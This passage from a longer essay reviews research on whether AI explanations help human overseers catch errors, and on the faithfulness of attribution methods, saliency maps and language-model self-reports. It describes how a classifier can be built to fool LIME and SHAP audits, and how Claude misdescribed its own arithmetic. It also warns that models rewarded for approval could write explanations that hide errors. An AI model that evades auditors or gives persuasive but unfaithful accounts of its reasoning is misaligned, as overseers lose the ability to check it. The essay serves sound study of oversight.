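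The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them shortly beforehand. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules. The delay covers Articles 12, 13 and 14. It may not formally cover Article 86, which is in a different chapter, but that article depends on the same high-risk classification and may be hard to enforce until the classification applies.

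## Do explanations help people notice when a system is wrong?

The AI Act's provision for human override is useful only if overseers know when to override the system, and explanations are supposed to help with that. Researchers have tested many times whether they do, but the results are easy to misread because explanations can improve people's decisions overall while making people worse at catching the system's errors.

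Suppose a system gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right in 80. Without explanations, people accept 70% of its right advice and 40% of its wrong advice. With explanations, they accept 85% and 60%.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (out of 80) | 56 | 68 |
| Wrong advice rejected (out of 20) | 12 | 8 |
| Correct decisions (out of 100) | 68 | 76 |

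With these explanations, people catch 8 errors instead of 12. They still make more correct decisions overall, because they agree more readily with a system that is usually right. If they agreed every time, they would make 80 correct decisions. A researcher who measured only correct decisions would therefore call the explanations a success.

The change in correct decisions depends on the system's accuracy, *p*, and on how much the explanations raise acceptance of right advice (*r*) and wrong advice (*w*):

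$$\Delta = p\,\Delta r - (1-p)\,\Delta w = 0.8 \times 0.15 - 0.2 \times 0.20 = 0.08$$

If the system were right only half the time, the same explanations would reduce correct decisions by two or three in 100. Even in the original example, where explanations prevent 12 needless rejections and let through 4 more errors, they do more harm than good if accepting an error is more than three times as bad as rejecting good advice. That is probably the case for a nurse deciding which patients can wait.

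### When the system is better than the person

People usually hope that explanations will reduce overreliance, which means accepting wrong advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that many of the studies in favour of explanations had used systems much more accurate than their users. In one study, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake got 51.1% right on their own and 74.6% when the system gave them a recommendation with an explanation. The system alone got 87.0%, so involving people made the answers less accurate.

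Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the system were about equally accurate. In two tasks, participants read 50 reviews, of beers or of books, and judged whether each was positive or negative. The system was right on 84% of these. In the third, participants answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The system scored 65% on these and people about 67%. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online. On the review tasks, they paid a bonus for accuracy above 90%, which nobody could earn just by following the system.

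Some participants saw the system's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which for the reviews meant highlighting the words that had most influenced the prediction. On the beer reviews, people got 82% right alone, 89% with the recommendation and confidence, and 88% with the highlighted words as well. People and the system together did better than either alone, but adding explanations did not measurably improve accuracy. Explanations also gave no significant gain over showing confidence on the book reviews or the LSAT questions.

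Those flat averages combine two effects. Explaining the system's answer tended to make people more accurate when the system was right, but on the beer reviews and the LSAT it made them less accurate when the system was wrong.

Of the explanations in this experiment, the LSAT ones are the most like what a language model writes today. The researchers found no software that could produce reasonable explanations, so one researcher wrote them, condensing those in a preparation book for right answers and composing supporting arguments in the same tone for wrong ones. Participants who received wrong advice therefore also received a competent argument for it.

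The book reviews were an exception. When the system was wrong about a review, explaining its prediction raised people's accuracy by 5% compared with showing only its confidence. Most of the system's mistakes were ones that people rarely made on their own, and participants found out after each review whether they had answered correctly. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people saw the system make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

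### Too much to look at

An explanation can also distract people from the case they are judging. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats with help from a simple formula. The formula added an amount for each feature of a flat, such as $350,000 for every bathroom. Some participants saw these amounts along with the predicted price, while others saw only the price, which was the same either way.

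A few of the flats were unusual. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula added as much for the extra bathrooms as it would in an ordinary home, so its predicted price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. For a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the formula made larger errors than people who saw only its prediction, and both groups did worse than people who had no model.

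A second experiment with lower prices gave much the same result. Participants who saw a two-feature version of the formula were the best at predicting its output, but this didn't help them notice when it was wrong. Asking people to predict a model's output may therefore not show whether an explanation helps them notice its errors.

In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared. In the fourth, some participants saw a one-line red warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning explained nothing about the model, but among participants who saw it, there was again no significant difference between those who saw the formula and those who didn't. The researchers think the disadvantage arose because the formula's details overwhelmed people, who then missed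 what was odd about the flat.

The visible formula did help the researchers, who saw that it overvalued bathrooms and used this to design flats on which it would fail. The explanation was useful for predicting where the model would go wrong, even though it hampered people who had to judge one flat at a time. Predicting errors is a different oversight task, usually done with more time and by a more expert overseer.

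### Making people think first

Asking people for their own estimate before they see the model's is one of several ways to stop them from agreeing automatically. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such methods, which they call cognitive forcing functions. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, recommended replacements, and showed how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste. In a quarter of cases, the AI missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and recommended replacing a different one.

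In the ordinary design, participants saw the advice and explanation immediately. Depending on the forcing design, they had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, click a button to see it, or decide before seeing it, with the option to change their answer afterwards. The table gives the share of answers that identified the right ingredient.

| | No AI | Explained advice at once | Explained advice with forcing |
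|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

This study shows the same pattern as the 100-case example, but with real people and a much bigger drop in accuracy when the AI was wrong. Explained advice made participants better at the task overall. But on the meals that the AI got wrong, people without help found the right ingredient about half the time, while people with explained advice found it about one time in twelve. The explanations didn't prevent this drop, though they may not have caused all of it, since no group received the advice without them.

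Forcing more than tripled the correct answers on the meals where the AI was wrong, but it didn't make people more accurate overall, so they must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. If the AI was wrong on exactly a quarter of the meals, the figures imply that people found the right ingredient in about 67% of the others, compared with 72% in the ordinary design. A hospital might accept that loss in order to catch more of the AI's errors, but a shop recommending recipes might not.

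Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted the system most tended to do worst when it was wrong. The benefit of forcing was clearer among people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of this group who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2% to 11%. Among the other participants, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could have been chance.

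### The cost of checking

It is tempting to conclude that people are gullible. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue instead that people weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain from it. In a simplified version of their argument, a person checks the advice if

$$(1-p)\,B > c$$

where *p* is the chance that the system is right, *B* is what a correct answer is worth and *c* is the cost of checking. If the system is right 80% of the time and a correct answer earns 50 cents, perfect checking gains the person 10 cents per case on average. If a correct answer earns 1 cent, it gains a fifth of a cent, and accepting everything is the sensible choice. An explanation can reduce overreliance if it lowers *c* by enough.

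The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 participants, using mazes with four exits. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. It highlighted a path to that exit as its explanation. When the recommendation was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The explanation made no clear difference to overreliance in small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves, or in medium-sized ones. It did reduce overreliance in the largest mazes, which were grids of 50 by 50 squares. The estimated reduction there was 1.74 on the scale of the study's statistical model (95% interval 0.89 to 2.76). For small mazes, the difference was 0.16, and the interval included zero.

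The form of the explanation mattered too. Some participants received the path as written directions ("left, left, up"), which contained the same information but were tedious to follow. They did no better than participants who received no explanation. In an exploratory version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw this version. People also overrelied less when the bonus for each correct maze was 50 cents rather than 1 cent.

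Fok and Weld (2023) turn this idea into a general theory in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that explanations help people make better decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer, so describing the system's reasoning isn't enough. A highlighted path through a maze allows verification, because a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves the answer right. Highlighted words in a beer review don't, because the reader still has to read the rest to see whether the reviewer changes their mind. The flat-price formula showed how a price was calculated, but not whether it was right.

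This explains most of the results, but it explains the meal experiment less well. The AI's list of recognised ingredients left out the one that mattered, so participants could have found the mistake by comparing the list with the photograph. Very few people found the right ingredient, even though this check seems easy. Perhaps a check has to be obvious as well as easy, as it was with the blue path. People who have already formed an opinion may also have more reason to look for a way to check the AI's answer.

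Fok and Weld doubt that better explanations can help much, because most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever explanation the system gives. The nurse can't verify that the woman with chest discomfort can safely wait, but she can check whether the model was right to treat the normal pulse as a sign of low risk. That is enough here because the nurse knows about the beta-blocker. It wouldn't be enough if the model misjudged a patient for a reason that nobody could see at the bedside.

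They also distinguish two standards for reliance. A nurse's reliance on the score is appropriate under the outcome-graded standard if the score was right this time, and under the strategy-graded standard if following it was a sensible policy given what she could know. If a score is right for 95% of patients and nothing looks amiss, following it can be appropriate under the strategy-graded standard even when the score turns out to be wrong. An experiment that counts caught errors uses the outcome-graded standard, which is somewhat unfair to the nurse but is the one the patient cares about.

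### Hundreds of experiments together

The largest summary of the earlier research found no overall benefit from explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in performance as *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference to either result, so they suggest that researchers focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI divide the work.

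That advice seems too sweeping. The average combines explanations that people can check in seconds with explanations that take as long to check as the task itself. The analysis also didn't measure how often people caught errors. An explanation that had no effect on accuracy could still have made people accept both more right advice and more wrong advice, with the two effects cancelling out, as Bansal and colleagues saw.

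When people were better than the AI at a task, people working with the AI did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One experiment in the analysis used an AI that was right 73% of the time on two tasks. With the AI's help, people's accuracy rose from 55% to 69% at spotting fake hotel reviews and from 81% to 90% at classifying birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, people will need more help from explanations to make that judgment as AI systems overtake the people who oversee them.

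Few of these experiments involved language models that write their own explanations. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later project by the same three researchers, is an automated review of experiments on generative AI, in which AI agents find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. By late October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. As before, people did better with AI than alone (*g* = 0.53), but the two together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). This time, people's gains over working alone were larger when the AI gave an explanation.

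The change is encouraging but doesn't show that people now notice more mistakes. The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. They also checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. More importantly, explanations would also produce a larger gain over unaided people if they only made people agree more often with an AI that was better than they were. People did gain most when the AI was better than they were.

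A language model could plausibly make people either better or worse at noticing its mistakes. It can answer the nurse's follow-up questions and point her to the entry in the record that she needs to check, which makes checking easier. It can also write a fluent defence of a wrong answer in a few seconds, similar to the LSAT arguments but without needing a preparation book as a source. To tell which effect is stronger, researchers need to report how well people do when the model is wrong separately from how well they do overall.

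### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller thinks much of the trouble comes from giving a recommendation at all. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023), he proposes "evaluative AI", in which the person considers the possible answers and the system supplies evidence for and against each one. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this with the usual approach, which it calls "recommend and defend". The nurse might ask about a heart problem and see which parts of the record point towards one and which point away, instead of seeing a low priority score followed by reasons for it.

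One way to calculate this is the weight of evidence, which compares how likely a piece of evidence *e* is if a hypothesis *h* is true with how likely it is if *h* is false:

$$\text{weight} = \log_2 \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \text{not } h)}$$

Suppose 40% of patients with a serious heart problem have a normal pulse, compared with 80% of other patients. The weight of a normal pulse is log₂(0.5) = −1, which counts against a heart problem. Among patients on beta-blockers, the figures might be 76% and 80%, giving a weight of about −0.07. A nurse who saw −1 beside "normal pulse" for a patient on beta-blockers could object that it doesn't apply. The system would show −0.07 only if someone had recorded the drug and the system took it into account.

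Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested an approach based on weights of evidence. Participants who used it made more accurate decisions and relied less on the system than people given a recommendation, or an explanation without a recommendation. However, they failed to follow the system when it was right (under-reliance) slightly more often than people given a recommendation. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a similar tool for images, with a demonstration that shows evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses.

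Other experiments suggest that showing both sides is not enough by itself. Bansal and colleagues tried highlighting the words that supported each of two possible answers, and an adaptive version that added the second side only when the system's confidence was low. The adaptive version made people less likely to agree with doubtful advice, but neither version made them significantly more accurate than showing only the system's confidence. People who doubt an answer still have to find the right one, which is a particular problem on the LSAT, where rejecting one option leaves three. Both versions also still recommended an answer, and Miller would remove the recommendation.

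In *Cases Are King*, the system predicted whether drinkers were over the legal alcohol limit and justified each prediction with a similar past case. Adding the most similar case with the opposite outcome made people rate the explanations as worse and less convincing, and trust the system less. People were often right to be less convinced, because the researchers had deliberately chosen examples so that about half the predictions were wrong, without telling participants which. The researchers nevertheless saw the lower ratings and trust as a disadvantage.

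The main practical objection to evaluative AI is that it takes effort to use. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* acknowledges that decision-makers may prefer a simple recommendation, and considers evaluative AI best suited to serious decisions for which people have time to explore the options. Miller accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions at scale. A nurse with a full waiting room may have only two minutes to make a serious decision, and a priority score with a warning about unusual cases might work better for her than a balanced list of evidence.

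### Answers that people can check

Developers could also train language models to write solutions that people can check. Rewarding a model only for correct final answers doesn't encourage it to show steps that a person could follow. Developers could instead give the full reward only when the answer is correct and a weaker checker, such as a smaller model or a person with little time, can confirm it from the written solution.

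For example, a model that calculates drug doses might output "250 mg" or "50 kg × 5 mg per kg = 250 mg". Both are correct if the patient weighs 50 kg. If she weighs 70 kg and her record is out of date, the nurse can quickly see the mistake in the second version.

The reward has to depend on more than the checker's approval, or training would favour any solution that convinced the checker, including one with a well-hidden mistake. The developer therefore needs problems with known answers, at least during training, and should train the checker on many persuasive wrong solutions. This is easiest in mathematics and programming, where a person or a program can often test each step or the finished result. It is hardest for judgements like the nurse's, where Fok and Weld's objection still applies.

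A solution written for someone to check may be nothing like the computation that produced the answer. This does no harm when a nurse is checking a dose, because the multiplication is right or wrong however the model arrived at it. It matters much more if the nurse wants to know whether the model will make the same mistake with the next patient.

### What the experiments leave out

Most participants in these studies were online workers who spent about 15 minutes on an unfamiliar task for a few dollars. Nurses know more, have more at stake, and use the same system for months, during which they might learn where it fails or stop checking its output. Researchers don't agree on how much expertise matters. In the 2024 analysis, the type of participant made no significant difference, but in the 2026 analysis, online workers gained less from AI than other participants. Neither analysis shows whether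 experts catch more errors.

The simulated and selected systems were also wrong unusually often, in roughly a sixth to a half of cases. People who see several mistakes in fifteen minutes have good reason to stay alert. The nurse would get much less practice at spotting errors with a triage model that made one serious mistake a week, so the experiments may well overestimate how many she would catch.

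Many studies of explanations don't count errors. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 publications, cites an earlier review which found that questionnaires in user studies mostly covered transparency, usefulness, usability, satisfaction and trust. Such ratings can be misleading. On the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw expert-written adaptive explanations found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the group with explanations was not significantly more accurate. A hospital could learn more by inserting known mistakes among the scores of past patients and counting how many its nurses catch with and without explanations. It should also count how many correct scores they reject.

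The most important gap in these studies is that hardly any of them tested a system that was rewarded for being believed. When the maze AI was wrong, it drew a line through a wall, which anyone could see. A language model trained on people's approval could learn to write explanations whose errors are hard to find. The LSAT experiment comes closest to testing this. A person wrote the arguments for the wrong answers, and participants who read them did worse on those questions than participants who saw only a confidence score.

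## Must an explanation match the computation behind the answer?

The LSAT participants read good arguments for wrong answers. An explanation can also misdescribe how the system works, even when the answer is right. Researchers call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing and faithful if it describes what actually caused the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, think it dangerous to confuse the two. They imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that sounds sensible but has little to do with how the model made the prediction. The judge may then rely on the prediction for reasons the model never used.

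An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful to the model's computation. In another of their invented examples, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make fewer mistakes, although the highlighting never showed which words affected the answer. People also can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because they would already need to understand the model to do so.

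A better test is to delete the words that an explanation rates as most important and see whether the output changes. This tests whether the explanation is faithful to the model's behaviour, meaning its outputs for different inputs. Faithfulness to the steps that produce those outputs is a stricter requirement, because two models can give the same outputs through different steps. Jacovi and Goldberg consider perfect faithfulness a "unicorn" and want researchers to establish when an explanation is faithful enough for a particular use.

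### One explanation for two models

Attribution methods give each input a number for its contribution to the output. One of the best known is SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It approximates Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. To calculate them for a model, start with every input at a baseline value, switch the inputs to their real values one at a time, and note how much each switch changes the output. The Shapley value of an input is its average change over all possible orders. With two inputs and a baseline of zero, there are only two orders, so the value of the first input is:

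$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[f(1,0) - f(0,0)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[f(1,1) - f(0,1)]$$

Suppose two alarm models each receive two inputs, "fast pulse" and "low blood pressure", coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. One model outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and the other outputs their average.

| | Model that needs both | Model that averages |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither sign | 0 | 0 |
| Output with one sign | 0 | 0.5 |
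| Output with both signs | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each sign when both are present | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the model that needs both, a fast pulse adds nothing if it is added first and 1 if it is added second, so its average contribution is 0.5. In the other model it adds 0.5 either way. If the blood pressure reading came from a faulty cuff and the patient's pressure was really normal, correcting it would drop the first model's output to 0 and the second's to 0.5. A nurse who knew only the two attributions couldn't tell which would happen.

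The attributions are correct by their own definition. According to *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019), Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy four conditions, including that they add up to the total change in the output and that inputs with identical roles get equal shares. But dividing credit fairly doesn't describe how a model combines its inputs. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example of a model that calculates $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$. If all three inputs are 1 and their averages are 0, each gets an attribution of 1, although changing the second or third input has twice the effect of changing the first.

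One remedy is to report interactions as well, which *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) recommends because values for single inputs can't show whether inputs reinforce or duplicate each other. For the two alarm models, the interaction is the output with both signs, minus the outputs with each sign alone, plus the output with neither. This is 1 for the model that needs both signs and 0 for the one that averages. However, a model with 30 inputs has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three to report. Even a complete list would describe only the model's behaviour. The model that needs both signs might multiply its inputs or pick the smaller one, and every interaction would be the same either way.

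Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem is general. They studied methods, including SHAP, whose attributions add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, and which score an input that doesn't interact with others as if it were the only input. For flexible models such as neural networks, these attributions can't be relied on to beat random guessing about whether raising an input would raise the output, or whether the output depends on that input at all.

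For example, a model might assign the same high risk to a very slow pulse and a very fast one. If the patient's pulse is very slow and the baseline pulse is very fast, pulse gets an attribution of zero, even though a normal pulse would have lowered the risk considerably.

The proof concerns what can go wrong without further assumptions about the model, and the methods work well on simple linear models. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on eight standard datasets. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times with changed inputs. The nurse could rely on the sentence about the woman's pulse because it came from this kind of check.

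### Pictures that look right

For images, attribution usually takes the form of a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested several methods by disrupting what the network learned and checking whether the maps changed. One test replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. Another trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it memorised its training images but could only guess on new ones.

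Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed the test because their maps hardly changed when the researchers randomised the network's weights, so the maps could not have reflected what the network had learned. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without using a network. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Some maps gave mixed results, with the outline of a bird still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, even though the maps' values had changed a lot.

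*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that whether a method passes the original test depends partly on the images. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided BackProp did produce different maps for trained and random networks. A method that fails the original test may therefore still be useful for some tasks.

Even a saliency map that passes testing shows only which parts of an image a network uses. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) prints two nearly identical maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute".

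The most recent of these tests is about a use people often cite in favour of saliency maps. In a well-known case, a map highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses, and researchers concluded that the network had learned to recognise horses by the watermark. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) checked whether maps can support such a conclusion. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark. In the second, half of each did, and in the third, none did.

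Only the first group of networks learned the shortcut. They ranked a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture about 92% of the time on images like their training images, but only 79% of the time when the watermark was equally common on both animals. Yet all five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in all three groups. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained at least 45% of the variation in the importance the maps gave to the watermark area, while the network's training explained at most 3%.

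The highlighting may have been accurate for individual images, since watermarks may also have affected the outputs of networks trained without them. Those networks did somewhat worse on watermarked images too. But an auditor wants to know which network *learned* to use the watermark, and the maps barely helped with that. The auditor could find out by comparing each network's accuracy with and without watermarks, as the researchers did.

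### Hiding a bias or inventing one

A company may also want an unfaithful explanation, and *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) shows how it could get one. LIME and SHAP both make altered copies of a case and record how the model scores them. Many of these copies don't look like real people, so the company can train its model to recognise them.

The researchers built a classifier that based its decisions only on race for real cases and on a meaningless input for altered copies. They tested it on data from COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether defendants will be arrested again. LIME rated the meaningless input as most important for every defendant in the test data. SHAP was harder to fool, but it still failed to rank race first for 84% of defendants, or 67% when the classifier used two meaningless inputs. The company would have to know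 roughly which method the auditor planned to use, since a classifier built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP.

An unfaithful explanation can also make a model seem to have a bias it doesn't have. Rudin gives the example of ProPublica, a news organisation that built a simple model of COMPAS scores, found that its model depended on race and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race could imitate COMPAS well even if COMPAS never used race. The scores could still be unfair to black defendants in that case, but the unfairness would need a different fix.

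Work from 2025 and 2026 has found more problems of this kind, even when nobody is trying to deceive. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) measured how much explanation methods work backwards from an output to reasons that fit it. They did this more when the researchers added a misleading input that was only correlated with the output, and their attributions moved further from the inputs known to matter.

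*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them for a single model can be complete, faithful and stable under retraining. If a lender retrains the same kind of model on the same data from a different random start, two correlated inputs can swap places up to half the time. The random start could therefore determine whether the lender tells an applicant that income was the main reason for her refusal. Averaging the attributions over many retrained models makes the ranking stable but leaves some inputs tied. However, the applicant's refusal came from one model, and European law entitles her to know the procedure the company "actually applied". An average over models that weren't used to decide her application might not satisfy that requirement.

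Researchers have also applied these methods to features inside a language model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared the attributions of 116 such features with the effects of changing them. The attributions had a correlation of only about 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effect, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and did not reliably show its direction. An attribution can therefore be unfaithful even when it uses the model's internal features.

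### How Claude says it adds

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: 6 + 9 makes 15, carry the 1, and 3 + 5 + 1 makes 9.

The researchers' graph showed a different method, with two parallel paths. One path estimated the size of the answer, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using a memorised fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. The researchers also traced the conversation in which Claude gave its explanation and found the same features.

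They suggest that the model learned to explain addition differently from how it learned to add. It learned to explain addition by imitating the many people in its training text who describe carrying the 1. It developed its own method of adding because that method produced right answers, and producing them didn't require the model to be able to describe the method.

The explanation is still a valid proof that 36 + 59 is 95, but it would be a poor guide to the model's mistakes. Someone who believed it would expect carrying errors, whereas the graph suggests that a bad estimate of the sum's size could produce an answer with the right last digit, such as 85 or 105.

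Explanations after the fact aren't always this far off. In another example from the same paper, Haiku read about a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and pain under her ribs, and was asked which other symptom to check for. It chose visual disturbances, then explained that her condition suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia had been active before the answer, and when the researchers suppressed them, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem. So preeclampsia was part of the reason for the original answer, though one case can't show how often such explanations are right.

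*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found that models whose explanations were rated more plausible also tended to give more faithful ones, but the sample was small and the ratings came from another language model. A tendency across models also wouldn't help a nurse decide whether to believe a particular explanation.

### Can a model report its own internal states?

Researchers can test self-reports more directly by planting a concept in a model's activations and asking the model about it. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses four criteria for a genuine report. The report must be accurate, which the account of carrying the 1 is not. It must also depend causally on the state it describes, so that changing the state changes the report. The model must not simply infer the state from text it has already written. Finally, the report must come from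 an internal representation *of* the state. A model that just outputs the word "ocean" when "ocean" is planted in its activations hasn't met this last criterion.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models could sometimes answer accurately about concepts that researchers had planted in them, though it notes that models never face this situation in ordinary use. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers planted a concept in the open model Qwen-32B during the first turn of a conversation and removed it before the second. They kept the visible text identical, so the text could not reveal the concept. With some prompts, the model's responses still carried information about whether the researchers had planted a concept and which one. The researchers call this introspection only in a narrow sense and don't claim that the model has a general ability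 to monitor itself.

The mechanistic study also found that reports depended on changes to the internal state, and interprets its results as showing that the model processes information about the state before it answers. But when *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) planted a state associated with pain, models that had not been trained to name it reported it no more often than in matched control runs, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. The state still changed the models' behaviour, researchers could detect it at the point where the answer formed, and models could learn to name it without error. Evidently, a model can contain information that affects its behaviour without reporting it.

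Overseers usually want to know why a model gave a particular answer, and none of these experiments tests that. Reporting a planted concept is probably easier than reporting the causes of a diagnosis, because there is only one thing to find and the question points to it. For now, engineers can use a model's explanation of its own answer to get ideas for what to test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which is about text descriptions of activations, argues that any such test must be able to prove the explanation wrong. Judging whether the explanation sounds right doesn't test it, and asking the model to confirm it is little better. Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is a different case, because the answer can depend on it ("Can a model's written reasoning serve overseers instead?").

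### When faithfulness matters

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that critics demand too much when they require explanations to match the model's computation. Doctors' explanations often don't match the mental process behind their judgements, and patients and colleagues rely on them anyway. The paper cites a study in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the AI's output came with a saliency map. With the maps, they were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

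The comparison with doctors is partly fair. When a colleague can check a doctor's reasons against the X-ray, it doesn't matter whether those reasons first led the doctor to the conclusion, as with the nurse checking a dose.

But Hatherley and colleagues also say that post hoc explanations give doctors a "functional understanding" of a system, which includes being able to predict how its output would change with different data. An explanation can do this only if it is faithful to the model's behaviour, at least for patients like the ones the doctor sees. The two alarm models differ in this respect. So the defence succeeds against critics who insist that every explanation must reproduce the model's internal steps, but it still depends on this weaker form of faithfulness.

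An explanation must be faithful to the model if it is used to support a claim about the model itself. "This model doesn't use race" may be false even if the explanation is convincing and the particular decision is right. The same is true of the claim that a watermark caused an output, or that a model will treat the next patient on a beta-blocker correctly. In many of these cases, the explanation only needs to be faithful to the model's behaviour, which an auditor can test by changing the inputs. The internal steps become important when the auditor can't try the relevant inputs or doesn't know which they are, and this is a reason to study circuits.

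Even a completely faithful explanation may be wrong about the world, as the pneumonia model's use of asthma showed. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) concludes that such explanations can support scientific hypotheses only alongside evidence from outside the model.

### Models that are their own explanation

Rudin proposes that when the stakes are high, we stop explaining black boxes and instead use models that people can read. She argues that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the original model completely would make the original unnecessary. If the explanation matches 90% of the time, the user doesn't know which tenth of the explanations are wrong.

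Her main example is a rule list that a program called CORELS learned from the Florida data. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On those data it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Having so many factors also makes data entry errors more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries on a 130-item form, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error.

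The rule list is both the explanation and the computation, so the explanation can't be unfaithful. The rules can still be unjust, and a defendant might well object to being judged by his age and sex. But he can see the rules and challenge them without a dispute about what the model does.

Rudin argues that using an interpretable model doesn't usually require giving up accuracy. She says simple models often do about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful columns, such as age and number of arrests. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results helped her team find mistakes in the data, which improved the predictions much more. She suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker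 rule would make companies report how accurate an interpretable alternative was.

Jacovi and Goldberg reply that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" has to be tested. Researchers treated the attention patterns in language models as built-in explanations until later work cast doubt on their faithfulness. This objection applies much more to elaborate models that people call readable without testing them than to a list of three rules.

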